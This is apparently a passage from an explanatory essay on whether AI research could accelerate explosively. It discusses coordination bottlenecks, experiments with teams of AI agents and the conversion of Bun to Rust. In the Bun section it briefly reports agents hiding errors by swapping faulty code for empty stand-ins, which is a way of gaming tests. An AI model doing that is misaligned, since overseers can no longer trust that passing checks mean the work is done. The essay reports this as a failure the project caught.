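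They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. These bottlenecks are tasks that AI can't yet do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for how much such tasks limit research, even with unlimited computing power:

maximum research capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. If σ is one half, automating 90% of tasks allows at most 100 times as much research as the humans could do alone, and automating 99% allows at most 10,000 times as much. As α approaches 100%, this limit grows without bound.

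Trammell's limit applies even when AI can do every task, because AI workers can still duplicate each other's work or have to wait for an experiment to finish. The six-year result therefore doesn't show that an explosion would still happen if parallel research were limited.

Output and coordination also have different roles in the two papers. In Davidson and colleagues' paper, output pays for research inputs, while in Trammell's, coordination determines how many of those inputs are useful. Suppose a company has 10,000 AI researchers but can coordinate only 4,000. Doubling its computing budget would give it 20,000 researchers but no extra progress, while improving coordination by 50% would let it use 2,000 more of the researchers it already has. If it instead had 4,000 researchers and could coordinate 10,000, a larger computing budget would speed up its research, but better coordination would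 not.

In practice the two are hard to separate, because improving coordination also costs money. The company in the first example could spend its extra budget on better simulators or faster chips instead of more researchers. Output could then raise the limit on coordination as well as the number of researchers.

So far, the wider economy seems to have played little part in this loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They also note that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, not revenue. Investors pay for research because they expect it to raise output later, so the money can arrive well before output rises.

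### Does collective progress rule out an explosion?

The writer Magnus Vinding contrasts two models of growth. In the first, individual intelligence is the main bottleneck, so smarter machines could cause explosive growth. In the second, which he favours, progress depends on many abilities, tools and institutions. He argues that because no single bottleneck limits all progress, removing one would not cause explosive growth.

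This is a good argument against an explosion that comes from improving just one thing. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system that needs two processes, only one of which AI researchers can improve. If each process uses half of the computing power, reducing one's use to zero only halves the total. They call this a "growth spurt" because progress speeds up and then stalls when the other process limits it.

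But Vinding's conclusion doesn't follow if AI improves many things at once. In the example of software and chips, neither could accelerate by itself, but the two together could. Kremer's model of population also had no single bottleneck, and it still produced hyperbolic growth. So because progress is collective, one AI system is less likely to get far ahead of the rest of the world, but the whole economy could still accelerate rapidly.

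Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas start from a similar premise and expect an explosion. They think it will come from large societies of people and AI agents rather than a single superintelligent machine. They compare this to the way writing and bureaucracy made earlier societies more capable.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* provides a possible mechanism, finding that when organizations share improvements, the field can become self-amplifying even if none of them would be alone. The figures for software and chips could also describe two laboratories, each of which gains 0.7% from a 1% improvement of its own and 0.4% from a 1% improvement by the other. The two would accelerate together even though neither would alone. However, competing AI companies have strong reasons to keep their best methods secret, so the 0.4% figure might be much lower.

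The history that Evans and colleagues rely on is weaker support for their prediction. It suggests that organisation matters, but not that organisation will improve fast enough to cause an explosion. Writing was a great advance in coordination, yet it took thousands of years to spread across the world. A society of AI agents might also gain a lot from being organised once and much less from each later reorganisation, as in Trammell's one-time jump. Evans and colleagues' prediction holds only if AI agents keep finding better ways to work together as their numbers grow, as in case 1 or case 2.

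### Could AI improve human coordination first?

A third possibility is that AI helps people coordinate before it can do research by itself. It could alert a scientist that another laboratory is running the same experiment, translate findings between specialities, or help rival firms negotiate data-sharing agreements. Some writers imagine a "coordination explosion", in which better-coordinated people build better coordination tools, which then improve coordination further.

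With a fixed number of people, such a loop would eventually run short of wasted effort to recover. If three quarters of all research is duplicated or never reaches anyone who could use it, perfect coordination would make useful research four times as large, but this gain could happen only once. Further gains would have to come from more researchers, better ideas or projects that had previously been too large to organise. Such large projects could still cause jumps, as in the O-ring model.

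Tools made for people might later raise the limit on AI researchers too. For example, a simulator that lets engineers test many designs at once would work just as well for AI agents. Early progress in human coordination would then make a later AI workforce less likely to run into Trammell's limit.

The opposite order is more likely to produce a sudden change. In round 5 of case 3, the company has 16,000 AI researchers but can use only about 5,000 of them. If someone then invented a way to coordinate them all, useful research would roughly triple almost at once, without any new chips or funding. This is probably the clearest way coordination alone could cause an abrupt change, though only the speed of research would jump, not technology itself.

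## What have teams of AI agents shown so far?

The most informative experiments on teams of AI agents so far use up to 100 of them, compared with the 16,000 AI researchers in the last example. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, for instance by writing a program, running it and correcting the mistakes. Unlike researchers studying islands, mines or universities, experimenters can give identical agents the same task and the same number of hours, and change only how they work together.

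### A hundred agents on one problem

Trammell suggests testing growing groups of agents on a problem such as training a small language model more efficiently. The test needs a fixed time limit because progress on any problem slows as the easy improvements run out. Without one, researchers could mistake that slowdown for a limit on parallel work.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came close to running this test. On 12 automatically scored tasks, it compared the best result from 100 agents working alone with the best from ten separate teams of ten. On four of those tasks, it also compared the best result from a single team of 100. Agents usually had 12 hours. Team members could post results on a shared forum but had no manager or assigned roles.

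| Task | One agent, on average | Best of 100 working alone | Best of ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in a mathematical proof (% filled) | 3.5 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Classifying items in a network (points) | 52.1 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Locating groundwater pollution (points) | 49.1 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Speeding up a calculation used in AI models (runs per millisecond) | 7.3 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
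| Speeding up an AI model's text output (tokens per millisecond) | 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The ten teams beat the 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. But a single team of 100 did worse than a single team of 64 on all four tasks. The ten small teams beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%.

Large teams seem to suffer because their members copy one another. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Fully connected groups of people in Derex and Boyd's experiment lost variety in the same way.

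Several small teams also have several chances of an unusually good result. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is

μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) is 0 for one attempt, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for 100. On the network task, a lone agent averages 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. A team of ten averages 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. A single large team gets only its own average, however much its results vary. The best size still depends on the task: on this one, two teams of 50 both reached the maximum score of 100.

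These results are direct evidence that coordination can speed up progress. A team of ten agents beat the best of ten lone agents on 8 of the 12 tasks, with the same model and the same number of hours. But the results don't suggest that speed grows more than proportionally with the number of agents. On the AI calculation, going from one agent to ten teams of ten multiplied the number of agents by 100 and the speed by about 2.3.

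The advantage of teams also depends on the model. Most of the experiments used a fairly small one, Qwen3.8-27B. When Wang and colleagues repeated eight tasks with the stronger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams were clearly ahead on only three. Teams of the weaker model had nearly tripled the score on the mathematical proof, but with the stronger model, lone agents were slightly ahead.

The decline at 100 agents is uncertain too, because most results for teams of 64 and 100 come from two runs per task. These teams wrote thousands of posts, but the forum's index showed each agent only the newest 100 and any it had not read. A better forum might have let larger teams keep improving. Trammell's test would also vary coordination tools such as the forum.

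Wang and colleagues tried one other form of organisation, in which a manager assigned the work to a team of ten. On all three tasks they report, these teams did worse than agents working alone, because workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. The researchers did not try to move the point at which large teams stop improving. Nobody seems to have run Trammell's full test yet.

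### Work that divides and work that doesn't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. Teams and single agents had the same total number of steps, so each team member had fewer.

| Task | Best kind of team, compared with one agent | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
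| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

The sixth set, which used a computer's command line, gave mixed results. Financial analysis divides well because agents can investigate different sources at the same time and combine what they find. The steps in each Minecraft task have to be done in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stones and crafted the wall. A team had one agent handle the recipe and another check an inventory that everyone could already see, which left only the third with necessary work.

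The most successful teams in financial analysis had a coordinating agent, but having a manager made the teams in the later experiment perform worse. So no single way of organising agents is always best. A coordinator may help when the parts of a job are clear in advance, and hinder agents that are still searching for an approach.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. The models they tested are more than a year old, and newer ones pass 45% on more sets of tasks. Teamwork on a given task may therefore become less useful as models improve, and remain most useful on problems that are still hard for one agent.

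Later comparisons have often been less favourable to teams:

- Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, tested six kinds of team on reasoning, coding and the use of tools. One beat the single agent by about 3 percentage points, and the other five trailed it by 2 to 9 points.
- In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team only tied with one agent on simulated household tasks, even with two to three times the computing power.
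- In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), going from one agent to eight cut one model's accuracy on logic problems by 27%. The amount of text the agents processed grew with the square of their number.

Studies disagree partly because researchers hold different things equal. *PACE* (2026) re-examines a study by Tran and Kiela, who gave single agents and groups of debating agents the same number of tokens (short pieces of text) to reason with. With 100 tokens, the debaters scored about 8 points higher, but that limit cut off everyone's reasoning. With 1,000 tokens or more, single agents scored 2 to 4 points higher.

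Work that has to happen in order can still be divided into stages, with each agent leaving a note for the next. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) mentions a system that completed a million-step task without an error by splitting it into single steps. Each handover can lose information, but a single agent may become less reliable as a task gets longer. The paper measures both effects on an accounting task and uses them to calculate how long a job must be before splitting it works better than giving it to one agent.

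*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a common measure for such results, the number of agents in a team that contribute independent evidence. Researchers could estimate from a small trial whether that number keeps growing as the team grows or reaches a ceiling. This would help address the lack of an agreed unit for coordination, at least for machines.

### Do the gains come in jumps?

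*AIRA_2* (2026) measured how research performance changed as one, two, four or eight agents worked for up to 72 hours. Each extra agent helped less than the one before, and a smooth curve fitted the results closely, with no sudden gain at any of these team sizes. This is evidence against a threshold in this range, though one could still exist for much larger teams.

The closest result to a sudden jump came from deleting agents' records of past attempts. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that single agents, separate agents and teams all tended to stall as these records grew, making smaller and smaller changes to what they had already tried. On a programming contest problem, a stalled team of four improved by an average of only 1.4% when it carried on, but by 9.2% when the experimenters deleted everything except the best solution and restarted it.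 The restarted team's runs cost little more than half as much. Each average comes from three runs, and the results varied widely, but they suggest that accumulating more knowledge can slow a search, as it may for human inventors.

Another of their tasks was to improve the training of a small language model, which is close to the problem Trammell suggested. Four agents working separately did no better than one agent with the same budget, while a team that shared its work and periodically forgot it reduced the model's error by about 2%.

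*AutoScientists* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for a team on a similar problem. Agents that divided themselves into three groups found seven improvements in 93 experiments, while a single agent found none in 100. But the team's final score was only about 0.5% better, and one of the seven improvements was a correction to the starting score to account for random variation.

Extra agents can also save time when they come with extra equipment. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent controlled its own robot, tested its own idea and could copy the others' successes. Adding more agents, each with its own robot, greatly shortened the search for a reliable way to do a task. But doubling the agents this way also means buying twice as many robots, so the experiment can't separate the effect of coordination from the effect of spending more.

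### Half a million lines in 11 days

The largest well-documented case outside these experiments is the conversion of Bun, a widely used program for running and testing JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used agents to convert its 535,496 lines in 11 days, with about 50 automated workflows and up to 64 agents running at once. He estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a year.

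The work could be divided because Bun already had tests containing about a million checks. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both the old and new versions. An agent could therefore find out whether its part worked without asking anyone else. In the two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

Sumner had to create some of the divisions first, because the old code was in effect one unit and he wanted to split it into about 100 packages. Many parts had circular dependencies, so he had agents work out where each piece should go and then move it. This exposed about 16,000 errors. A program sorted them by package and file and divided them among the 64 agents.

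Coordination still failed several times. Within two minutes of starting on the full set of files, agents were interfering with one another's unsaved work, and Sumner had to ban the commands responsible. Some agents later got rid of errors by replacing the faulty code with empty stand-ins. Two other agents checked each piece of work to catch such mistakes, without seeing the reasoning behind it. The computer also limited the work, because a single slow search could freeze its disk for minutes.

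In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), by contrast, teams building new applications used the least text per agent when they had about eight members. Larger teams used more because their agents had to coordinate more. Sumner could probably use many more agents because the old program already defined what every part should do.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the Claude models he used, so he isn't a neutral source. But Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun inside his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool, which supports the claim that the new code was in use. Anthropic says its individual developers also moved ten code packages to new languages within a month. The intended result of all this work was known in advance, so it is weak evidence about whether agents can make discoveries faster.

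### When nobody can check the answer automatically

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a harder task. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and asked an agent that could delegate work to other agents to answer each one. It had six days, $3,000 for running the AI model and further funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

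The agents did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. They also reviewed the literature, and their early ideas resembled those of the human researchers. Yet the researchers scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Within ten hours, the agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing direction.

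Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a shortage of computing power didn't limit them. Separate teams might have kept working on more of the early ideas, as they did on the scored tasks, but someone would have had to recognise the best result. The AI reviewers in the agents' own checks rejected every draft, so nobody knows whether they could tell a good paper from a bad one.

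Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the answers. A repeat of one project with another company's model failed in much the same ways. Newer models have since surpassed both, but Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that none of six newer models, each tested alone, met its standard for an employee on real work tasks.

### Where the work piles up

Speeding up one stage of a project can leave more work waiting at the next. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. At the upper end, that is about twice as much coding per release. Some of the extra code may have gone into larger or better releases, but much of it may have been waiting for people to review, test or approve it.

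In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it was running about 30,000 agents at once and that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research work, a share its own models had estimated. But it found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

This doesn't mean the 30,000 agents had reached a limit on coordination. If the 26% of the work that AI leads also takes 26% of the time, completing it instantly would make the whole only about 35% faster, because people still lead the other 74%. The result could also be explained if, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, AI doesn't yet improve research enough to keep progress accelerating. To detect a coordination limit, Anthropic would have to add agents while keeping the model and the human staff the same, and measure how much the output of useful research increased.
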